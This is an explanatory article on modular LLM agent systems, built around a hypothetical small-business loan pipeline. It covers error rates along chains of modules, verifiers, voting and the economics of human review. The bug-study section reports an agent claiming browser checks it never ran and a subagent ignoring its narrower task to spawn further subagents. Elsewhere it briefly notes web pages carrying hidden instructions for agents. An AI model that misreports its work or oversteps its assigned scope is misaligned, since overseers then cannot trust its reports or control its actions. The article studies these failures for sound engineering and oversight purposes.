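# Modular LLM agent systems for complex decisions: why they are hard to engineer and why they still rely on people

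## What a modular agent system is and where people fit in

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, takes a text and produces a continuation of it. A modular LLM agent system divides a task among several modules, each with its own job, such as planning, searching, calculating, checking or writing up the result. Most modules are LLMs with their own instructions, and ordinary software connects them. Companies build such systems for work that is too long or too varied for a single exchange with a chatbot. Where a mistake would be expensive, they usually keep a person involved to approve the result, correct it or stop the run. Practical problems arise because information can be lost as it passes between modules, and because the person has to judge work they did not do.

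### From model to agent

An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. An LLM on its own answers once and stops, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) calls this a generator rather than an agent. An agent acts through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a web search, a database query or a calculator. The model only produces text. When that text is formatted as a tool request, other software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next.

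Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the loop as three steps in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The model π turns the history of the task so far into an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E, meaning everything the tools can reach, returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). The software then appends both to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ), and the loop repeats. The history starts with only the task description and grows with every turn. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the software has to shorten the history in a long task. The model can no longer see the removed text unless the software retrieves it from a memory, such as a file or database outside the window.

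The software around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the task is stored, when checks run and when the work may stop. It can also keep the trace, which is the full record of one run with every message, action and result in order. The harness can enforce permissions too. If a bank wants a person to approve every outgoing email, it can put that request in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or it can have the harness hold each email until someone releases it. Designing this layer is called harness engineering, and it now has its own literature.

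### Four ways of joining agents

In a single-agent system, one model with one running record of the task makes all the decisions. The model may use many tools and criticise its own drafts, but Kim and colleagues still count it as one agent because the criticism takes place inside the same record. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that each have their own record and exchange messages or share files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two copies of one model with identical instructions are two agents if each has a separate record.

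Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. Independent agents work separately, and a final step gathers their outputs; in the version the researchers tested, this step only joins them without comparing them. In a centralised system, an orchestrator (an agent or a program) divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and the workers do not communicate with one another. The designer has to decide whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the rounds end. Peer-to-peer agents, which the researchers call decentralised, all exchange messages with one another over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid system has an orchestrator and also lets some workers exchange messages directly.

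The arrangements can use very different amounts of computing. If each agent takes ten steps, a single agent makes ten calls to the model, while four independent agents make forty, plus one to gather the results. If the four agents instead work under an orchestrator or debate each other for three rounds, with ten steps per agent in each round, the total exceeds 120.

Other writers sort systems by shape. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add the chain, in which each module hands its output to the next. Companies tend to build something close to a chain for their customers. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connected agents. Those that did mostly passed a case from one stage to the next, often with only one agent active at a time.

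### A loan application, step by step

A hypothetical bank uses five modules to prepare its decisions on small-business loans. Parts of its system have real counterparts. First Internet Bank, a US lender, uses agents to check whether loans under a federal small-business programme comply with the rules. That review used to take eight to ten hours and now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). *CreditXAI* (2025), a research system for rating companies' credit, assigns business, financial and governance analysis to separate agents.

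| Module | Receives | Passes on | May use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Application, tax returns, financial statements | Figures in fixed fields, with page references | The applicant's file |
| Researcher | Name, industry and address of the business | Findings on the owner, the industry and the local market, with sources | Web search, credit-bureau queries |
| Analyst | The reader's fields and the researcher's findings | Ratios and a draft recommendation | Calculator, the bank's credit policy |
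| Critic | The draft recommendation and the original documents | A list of objections | The applicant's file, read-only |
| Report writer | The corrected figures and the objections | A memo for the loan officer | The bank's memo template |

The orchestrator is an ordinary program. It starts the document reader and the researcher together, runs the analyst when both have finished, and sends the draft back to the analyst if the critic flags a problem. The loan officer reads the memo and decides whether to sign it.

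A bakery asks for a $250,000 loan over seven years at 9% interest to open a second shop. The loan would add about $48,000 a year to the $12,000 the bakery already pays on older debts, for a total of about $60,000. The document reader finds $84,000 of income available for debt payments in the latest tax return. The analyst divides $84,000 by $60,000 to get a debt-service coverage ratio of 1.40. The bank's policy requires at least 1.25, and the draft recommends approval.

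The critic compares the draft with the tax return and finds that the reader counted an $18,000 insurance payout after a flood as income. Without the payout, the bakery has $66,000 to cover $60,000, a ratio of 1.10, and the recommendation no longer meets the policy. The report writer puts the new ratio into the memo, along with the researcher's finding that a large apartment building will soon open beside the new shop. The loan officer, who has met the owner, can now refuse, offer a smaller loan or ask for more collateral.

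If the critic had received only the analyst's draft, it would have found the division correct and raised no objection. The memo would then have contained a silent error, which is a wrong result that looks complete and triggers no warning. Such errors multiply along a chain at a rate that can be calculated. As a precaution starting at the first handoff, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a travel-booking agent finds the field for the departure airport empty and asks for it, whereas with a sentence of plain text it could have guessed. With a field for one-off income, the question of the flood would have come up before the analyst did any arithmetic.

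### Why builders split the work

One agent with all the tools could handle the bakery's application from start to finish. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises builders to try a single agent first, though they have several reasons to use more than one.

Limited context is one reason to divide work among agents. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order, which adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to its record, although it needs only 50 to 100 of them. A separate agent can do the lookup and return the short version. The bakery's tax returns pose the same problem on a larger scale.

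Specialisation also helps because an agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, and instructions that suit a report writer may conflict with those that suit a critic. Agents can also work in parallel, as the document reader and the researcher do here. Anthropic regards thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel work, since the extra computing often makes the whole run slower than a single agent's.

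The case for separation is stronger for checking. A verifier is a test, program, model or person that judges whether an output is correct before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* stresses that a model starting from an empty record does not inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the work. But if the critic and the analyst are copies of one model, they still share any blind spots that came from training, which Reid and colleagues list among the risks of such systems.

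The last reason, and the one most familiar to banks, is separate permissions. Reid and colleagues compare them to the rules of human organisations, which give each role only the access it needs and don't let anyone both initiate and approve a consequential action. The researcher reads web pages written by strangers, some of which contain hidden instructions meant for AI agents, so it should have no access to the bakery's accounts.

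The drawback is coordination cost, the success, time or money that a system loses because its agents must inform one another. Each agent has to compress what it knows into a message, which loses some information. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The company also warns against dividing work by type, with one agent to plan, one to build and one to test, because all of them need the same background. This criticism applies to the loan system, where the document reader and the analyst both depend on the tax returns, and the payout was missed in the handoff between them. A builder who took the advice would probably merge those two modules and keep the researcher and the critic separate.

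### What makes a decision complex

A complex decision requires weighing several kinds of incomplete evidence, cannot be quickly checked for correctness, and is hard to reverse. The decision on the bakery's loan meets all three conditions. In its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, asked banks about twelve kinds of information, from credit scores to the loan officer's own assessment. The average bank evaluates eight of them for most or all loans of $250,000. Some of this information is "soft", the survey's term for information that is hard to reduce to a number and is less useful to anyone other than the person who gathered it. The bakery owner's explanation of the business plan is soft information, and no module in the bank's system received it firsthand.

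The bank learns whether the loan was a good one only over seven years of payments, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out. It also bears the loss if the loan goes bad, since banks generally keep the risk of small-business loans on their own books, as the FDIC (2024) noted when it announced the survey.

Code with a full test suite is a simpler matter. The tests run in minutes and show which parts fail, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change before it reaches customers. Reid and colleagues treat software as the exception among fields of work for this reason, and contrast it with law, where only a qualified practitioner can check the result. (Tests cover what their writer thought of, so even here the contrast is one of degree.)

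LLMs can be tested on parts of a loan file. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored LLMs on questions about synthetic mortgage applications. The best closed-source model reached 80.8% on F1, which penalises both missed items and false ones. The researchers could compute this score because they had created the applications and knew the correct answers, which a bank does not have for a real applicant.

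Large banks are less likely to let software approve a loan on its own when the loan is larger. In 2022 FDIC data on older credit-scoring software, 28% of large banks let a program approve a $25,000 loan with no human discretion, compared with 11% for a $250,000 loan and 1% for loans of $1 million or more.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each action before it happens. The harness pauses before the researcher queries the credit bureau or emails the bakery's accountant, and waits for the person's approval or refusal. A run with forty tool calls therefore produces forty approval requests.

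The loan officer approves the final decision, which takes one request per application. An error from an early step appears as a finished figure in a tidy memo, and the officer will find it only by going back to the documents. Both positions put a human in the loop, meaning a person whose approval, correction or choice the system needs before it continues.

A human on the loop is a supervisor who watches the runs and can interrupt any of them. The system does not wait for the supervisor, so this works only if problems develop slowly enough for someone to notice them. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through connected agents faster than a person can step in.

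The last place for a person is after decisions have been made. An auditor takes fifty of last month's thousand memos and compares each with its trace and the original documents. This review comes too late to help the bakery, but it may show that the document reader regularly counts insurance payouts as income. An officer reviewing a single file would be unlikely to see that pattern.

Systems can combine these positions. The templates in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, which include agents that build financial models and review statements, leave users to approve work before it reaches a client or anyone acts on it, and log every tool call for later inspection. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also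 wants organisations to audit the human oversight, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking (automation bias). However, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that many banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos without updating their own rules.

In all four positions the bank decides in advance when a person looks. Escalation instead lets the system stop and hand a question to a person. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a small-business lending system that sends a case to an expert if either of two statistical measures of the model's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. Such a rule can catch an error only if the model's output shows some uncertainty. It might have shown none about the bakery's $84,000, since that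 figure does appear on the tax return and the mistake was in what it included.

The choice among these positions largely determines a system's autonomy, meaning how much it does, and with what consequences, before a person must or can step in. Regulators and researchers have proposed scales for measuring autonomy. Banks have long had a rough scale for their employees, which is the size of loan that an employee may approve alone. According to the FDIC, 89% of small banks let the first-level approver authorise $25,000, and 43% let that person authorise $250,000.

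## What calculation predicts about chains of modules and human checks

In the bakery's case, one module misread one line of a tax return, and the mistake would have passed through every later module if the critic had not opened the original. We can use probability theory to estimate roughly how often such mistakes spoil a run, how much a verifier helps, and when a person's review is worthwhile. These estimates depend on assumptions about how LLMs fail, and researchers have tested several of those assumptions.

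### Errors multiply along a chain

Suppose a system takes n steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole chain is right is pⁿ.

If each of the loan system's five modules takes one step and is right 97% of the time, the chain succeeds 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Real modules take several steps each; the researcher, for example, may run half a dozen searches. With 20 steps, the chain succeeds only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). For a bank to get 95% success over 20 steps, each step would have to be right about 99.74% of the time (the twentieth root of 0.95), so the error rate per step would have to fall from 3% to 0.26%.

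This is the chance of a flawless run, which can be lower than the chance of a good decision. If the document reader had recorded an income of $83,000 instead of $84,000, the debt-service ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 1.40, still above the bank's minimum of 1.25. So n should include only the steps where a mistake would change the decision.

### What a verifier adds

If a verifier checks every step and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 89% of the time.

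That result assumes the verifier has the same chance of catching any error. But if the worker and the verifier are copies of one model, both may mistake an insurance payout for income. Let b be the share of the worker's errors that fall in shared blind spots, where the verifier catches nothing. If the verifier still catches 80% of the rest, its overall catch rate is 0.8 × (1 − b), and much of the gain disappears.

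| Share of errors in common blind spots | Error rate per step after checking | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 3.0% | 86% | 54% |
| None | 0.6% | 97% | 89% |
| A quarter | 1.2% | 94% | 79% |
| Half | 1.8% | 91% | 70% |
| All | 3.0% | 86% | 54% |

In the ideal case, adding a second verifier of the same kind raises success over 20 steps from 89% to 98%. If half the errors are invisible to both verifiers, the second one raises success only from 70% to 73%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 74%. A different kind of check would help more, such as a program that flags any income line labelled as insurance.

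### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps fail independently, that the error rate stays the same throughout, and that the system never recovers from a mistake.

The steps probably don't fail independently, because some files are harder than others. If half the bank's applications are clean, with 99.5% of steps right, and half are messy, with 94.5% right, the average is still 97%. But the 20-step chain succeeds on 90% of the clean files and 32% of the messy ones, or 61% overall. The formula's 54% therefore underestimates the overall success rate and greatly overestimates the rate for messy files.

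A constant error rate is the basis of a well-known model of agent success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks and records how long people need for the same work. Ord measured length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute after getting that far without failing. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with the length of the task, just as a radioactive sample decays, and each agent has a half-life T₅₀, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

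S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. The agent reaches 80% on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth.

The model fitted METR's early-2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. The best agent in those data succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The 15-minute tasks were a quarter as long, whereas the model predicted about a third. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long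 tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Ord has since changed position. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

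S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which would mean that both become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability a bank would want. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes if the hazard is constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length twenty times longer. Ord concluded that nobody yet knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

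Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling curve even if agents don't fail less as they proceed, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and fifteen minutes on the other half. Its average success is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would predict 20% on the two-hour tasks (45% squared). The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy kind.

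Zhao (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated runs of each task can help, but only on the assumption that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part done alone.

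Zhao tested that assumption on chains of small sums, each of which used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 48, which shared the first 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A later experiment with different settings compared runs that were correct through step 18. The model made an error in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of these runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect at 48 and 96 steps.

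A builder who measures p on short tests and raises it to the power of the number of steps in a longer task may therefore overestimate how often that task will succeed. Zhao also found that when the model received the correct answer to step 24 and did the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short version. Zhao tested two small models on arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect in a loan system is unknown.

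The assumption that systems never recover is too strict in principle, since the critic in the bakery example caught the payout. Still, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 72% of 95 failed multi-agent runs, the record contained evidence against the error, and that agents seldom acted on it. The sample did not include runs that recovered fully, so it cannot be used to estimate how often systems recover.

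### A million steps without an error

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is effectively zero. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed that many without an error by changing how the steps were carried out.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate dropped to zero.

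The researchers made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning.

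If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks remain practical. This depends on giving each agent a single step. If each agent handles several, the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because fewer of an agent's answers are right at every step.

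For the 20-step loan chain with 97% accuracy per step, the same formula gives a success rate of 99.9% with voting, compared with 54% without it. The bank could not count on this improvement, since voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the document reader identifies the insurance payout as a separate item only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%, and the near-unanimous vote makes the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

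Small steps make the right answer more likely to win the vote and make votes easy to count. Two calls that choose the same disk and peg give identical answers, but two credit memos will never match word for word, so someone would have to judge whether they agree. Unlike a bank assessing loans, the researchers also knew the correct answer at every step, so they could measure error rates on a sample beforehand, then choose the cheapest suitable model and the number of votes.

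Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They tested only the first and supplied the strategy in the prompt. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which they used to study long runs. Even on this puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. In the loan system, voting would suit copying figures from a tax return much better than judging the owner's business plan.

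### The cost of dividing information

In the puzzle, every voter saw all the information it needed. A multi-agent system that divides information among its agents has to bring it together again. If all n agents can communicate with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 communication paths, which means 10 for five agents, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. An orchestrator reduces this to one path per worker, but everything the workers have learned must then fit into the orchestrator's record.

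Economists studied this problem long before LLMs existed. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) began a line of work on groups whose members share a goal but have different information. One result is that dividing information among agents cannot beat an ideal agent that sees everything. The team's final decision depends only on the facts its members hold between them, whatever they report to one another. An ideal agent with all those facts could work out what each member would have reported and make the same decision, so it can always do at least as well as the team. It does better whenever a report leaves out something that matters.

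The argument assumes an ideal agent. Real LLMs have limited context, so a team can do better than a single model because each member has less to read. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided tasks between two models and found a few cases in which the pair did better than one model with all the information, but the pair usually did worse. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 22.9 percentage points when the decisive facts were spread across a team.

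More discussion cannot always make up for a poor report. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's chance of failure into two parts, V(H) + e(H), where H is all the information the planner has received. V(H) is the failure rate of the best possible decision based on H, and e(H) is the extra failure rate from using H badly. A critic that rereads the same reports can reduce only e(H). Reducing V(H) requires new information, for example from the original documents.

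In one of their models, two providers must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose they have a slot in common, and their reports narrow it down to ten equally likely candidates. A coordinator that may look up only two of these in the providers' records will find the right slot at most 30% of the time, because each lookup and one final guess adds a 10% chance. Better reasoning can't raise that limit, which is also why the bakery's critic needed the tax return.

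The wording of a report matters as well as its length. In another example, a service centre has twelve appointments and its own staff can cover eleven, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has a record of suitable providers. A specialist who can send only one yes or no can report either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. A yes to the first question completes the plan at once. A yes to the second is more likely, but the coordinator must then open the record to find out who is free. Ao and colleagues showed that reports designed to settle as many cases as possible immediately can leave the remaining ones needing a great deal of work to finish.

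### When a human check pays

A human reviewer is also a verifier, with a salary and a chance of being wrong. In this calculation p stands for the probability that the system's decision is wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of wrong decisions, and each catch avoids a loss L, so the expected benefit per case is p·c·L. Each review costs r. The reviewer also overturns a share f of the decisions that were right, at a cost K each time, which adds an expected cost of (1 − p)·f·K. Review pays when

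p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·K.

Solving for p gives the error rate above which the bank should pay for a review:

p > (r + f·K) / (c·L + f·K).

Suppose catching an error saves the bank $20,000, a review costs $50, and the reviewer never overturns a correct decision. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, review pays for itself once the system is wrong in more than 0.42% of cases. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the threshold rises to 2.5%. A 20-step chain that succeeds 95% of the time is above both thresholds if the 5% of runs that fail lead to wrong decisions. When errors are this expensive, it can make sense to keep a human reviewer even if the system is rarely wrong and the reviewer misses most errors. If an error cost only $200, the better reviewer would pay for itself only where the system was wrong in more than 42% of cases.

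Wrongly overturned decisions can change this result considerably. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested people who approved or refused agents' actions. With a conventional prompt, they caught 45% of the unsafe actions and refused 8.3% of the harmless ones. If loan officers had the same rates, and turning away a good borrower cost the bank $5,000, the threshold would be about 5%, compared with 0.56% without the wrong refusals. The best interface in the experiment raised the catch rate to 76% but raised wrong refusals to 14.2%, so the threshold would again be about 5%.

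A more expensive review may also be better value. Suppose an officer who reads only the memo costs $50 and catches 10% of errors, while one who goes back to the tax returns costs $200 and catches 60%. If neither overturns correct decisions, the full review pays for itself once the error rate reaches 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for the quick one.

The bank can choose which files to review. If 2% of decisions are wrong overall, the quick review is not worth $50 for every file. But if the error rate is 11% for a tenth of the files, perhaps those with unusual income, and 1% for the rest, the review is well worth $50 for that tenth. Escalating only the risky files therefore makes economic sense, provided the system can recognise them. The formula also treats c as fixed, although a reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking carefully.

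### How often to ask for confirmation

The review formula covers one check on a finished decision. An agent that works in many steps can also ask for confirmation along the way. Frequent checks take up the person's time, but a single check at the end may come after an early mistake has ruined the later steps.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; CHI 2026) develops a model for choosing these points. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants usually looked at the result and, if something was wrong, searched through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waited while it redid the rest.

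The model calculates the expected time for this cycle. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C + P·T*(j) + Σₘ Qₘ·[Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + T*(m − 1)].

C is the time to check step j, and P is the probability that all the steps since i are right, given by the chain formula. If they are all right, the task continues from j. Otherwise the first mistake is at some step m between i + 1 and j, with probability Qₘ. The person then spends Dₘ finding it and Fₘ explaining the correction, the agent spends Rₘ redoing steps m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step. T* is the shortest expected time from a given step if all later checks are in the best places. The computer starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from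 each earlier step.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents on three tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. The assumed success rate per step ranged from 87.5% for the 8-step shopping task to 93% for the 16-step game. At these rates, the chain formula predicts that each task would finish without a mistake about a third of the time. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

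Every trial in this comparison contained a planted mistake. In ordinary use some runs would have none, and the extra checks would only slow them down, so the average saving would probably be smaller. In the model, a check also always reveals whether the work is right, which corresponds to c = 1 in the review formula. But in the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as wrong because a slightly more expensive hotel had better transport.

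Time is the only loss the model counts, and it assumes that the agent can redo any step. A bank can rerun the document reader in minutes, but it cannot take back a loan it has already paid out. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

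## Studies of the software that connects the modules

The chain formula counts a step as right or wrong by the module's output. Ordinary software carries that output to the next module, and a correct output can go wrong on the way. Researchers have read the code of agent projects to see what this software contains, and bug reports to see what breaks.

### What builders include

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 public projects, 67 of them open source, as they stood in March 2026. AI agents helped search each project against a fixed checklist, and people made the final judgements. A second check of 15 projects agreed with the first on 94% of entries.

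Of the 70 projects, 49 could divide work among several agents. The most common arrangement, used by 13 projects, was an orchestrator with workers. All but three projects supplemented the context window with summaries, files, databases or some combination of these to hold information. About 17% ran tools with no separation from the rest of the computer. For security-relevant events, 40% kept no record, 35% kept plain text logs, and the remaining quarter kept structured records of the kind a bank would want when investigating a bad loan.

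These counts show only that a feature exists in the code, not that it works well, and companies' private harnesses may differ. Reading the code was still useful because it showed that several projects that seemed to let agents start further agents without limit actually cap the depth.

Research on building such systems covers testing much more than maintenance or requirements (deciding what the system should do and may do). For *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened 5,354 records and analysed 355 published or accepted papers. Of these, 215 address testing, 127 architecture, 49 maintenance and 26 requirements, and a paper can count in more than one group. There are many controlled evaluations but little evidence from sustained use. A builder can therefore find much more advice on testing an agent before release than on keeping it working after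 someone changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

### What breaks

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classifies 409 bugs that developers had fixed in five frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. It excludes cases where the software worked as intended but the model did the task badly. About half the bugs (212) were ordinary programming mistakes, such as an unhandled special case. Another 88 were specific to agents: 48 arose in the exchange with the model, 24 in the handling of context and 16 in coordination. Most of the rest came from faulty documentation or conflicts with other software.

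Of the 409 bugs, 54% showed up as a crash or an error. This figure probably overstates how common crashes are, because crashes are easy to notice, report and fix.

Other bugs appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness mishandles it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for these bugs in 32,373 reports from two coding agents (Codex and Gemini-CLI) and two frameworks (LangChain and CrewAI). Automatic filters reduced the reports to 3,037 that had drawn enough discussion to analyse, and two researchers found 255 of the bugs in those reports.

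| What the user sees | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | An agent describes checks it ran in a browser, but it never had access to the browser tools |
| Crash | 71 | A model replies in plain prose where the software can read only marked-up actions |
| Error message instead of an answer | 34 | A request to question a co-worker omits the co-worker's name |
| Retry loop | 33 | An agent keeps trying to replace text that is not in the file |
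| Hang | 9 | A command times out, but the harness goes on waiting for a leftover process |

Users discovered the silent errors by comparing the agent's answer with the tool log or the files it had changed. The sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed, so the true share of silent errors may be higher than 42%. Neither study measures how often such bugs make a run fail.

The same model behaviour can cause different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model passed an unexpected value to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model and let it try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. A builder who switches frameworks may therefore replace crashes with retry loops, which are less visible and more expensive, even if the model stays the same.

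### What must be engineered between two modules

Page 6 of the bakery's financial statement shows that the bakery pays $1,000 a month on its older debts, which is the $12,000 a year used in the earlier calculation. The document reader extracts this figure correctly, and it then has to pass through several pieces of software before it reaches the loan officer.

The reader's message must be in a format that the analyst's software can process. Suppose the bank's format has fields for the amount and the page but none for the period, so the reader puts "monthly" in a notes field. The message passes every format check, because such checks catch missing or malformed values but not misleading ones. A valid value can also change in transit. In one bug that Chen and colleagues examined, a model wrote an acceptable description of a code change, but the command line treated the words between two backticks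 as a command and dropped them.

The harness also determines what context the analyst receives. The bakery's documents are long, so the harness has a model summarise the reader's output. The summary keeps the $1,000 but omits the note that it is monthly. The analyst treats the figure as annual and adds it to the $48,000 for the new loan. It then divides the bakery's income of $66,000, which this time excludes the insurance payout, by the $49,000 total. It gets a ratio of 1.35, which is above the bank's minimum of 1.25, but the correct ratio is 1.10.

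Codex lost information in a similar way. Its automatic summary left out the files the agent had already edited, and the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. Passing on everything can also cause errors. In another Codex bug, a subagent received the orchestrator's whole history, ignored the note that gave it a narrower task, and tried to start subagents of its own.

Modules that share a case file need rules about which of them may change each entry. If the document reader is slow, the orchestrator may start a second copy of it. The second copy converts the payment to $12,000 a year and saves it, and then the first copy finishes and overwrites the entry with $1,000. This can happen even if the first copy is working correctly, because it cannot detect that another has taken over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a defence that numbers each assignment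 and rejects changes from any copy that doesn't have the latest number.

Permissions can keep a module from catching the error. The analyst cannot open the applicant's file, so it can't check whether the $1,000 is monthly. The restriction protects the applicant's data but makes the analyst depend entirely on what the reader passes on.

The critic can open the file and would probably find the words "per month", but it is slow, and a timeout ends the wait after two minutes. The harness must then distinguish a critic that had no objections from one that did not respond. If it records both as an empty list, the orchestrator continues and the memo reports a ratio of 1.35. Gemini-CLI once had a similar fault. When the model returned an empty response, the program silently dropped the user's latest request and continued.

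Stopping rules have to distinguish finished work from work that stopped early. If the analyst and the critic may exchange up to three drafts, the orchestrator should record whether they agreed or ran out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe a manager agent that gave an incomplete answer before it had results from all its parallel subtasks. Wang and colleagues found runs in which a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

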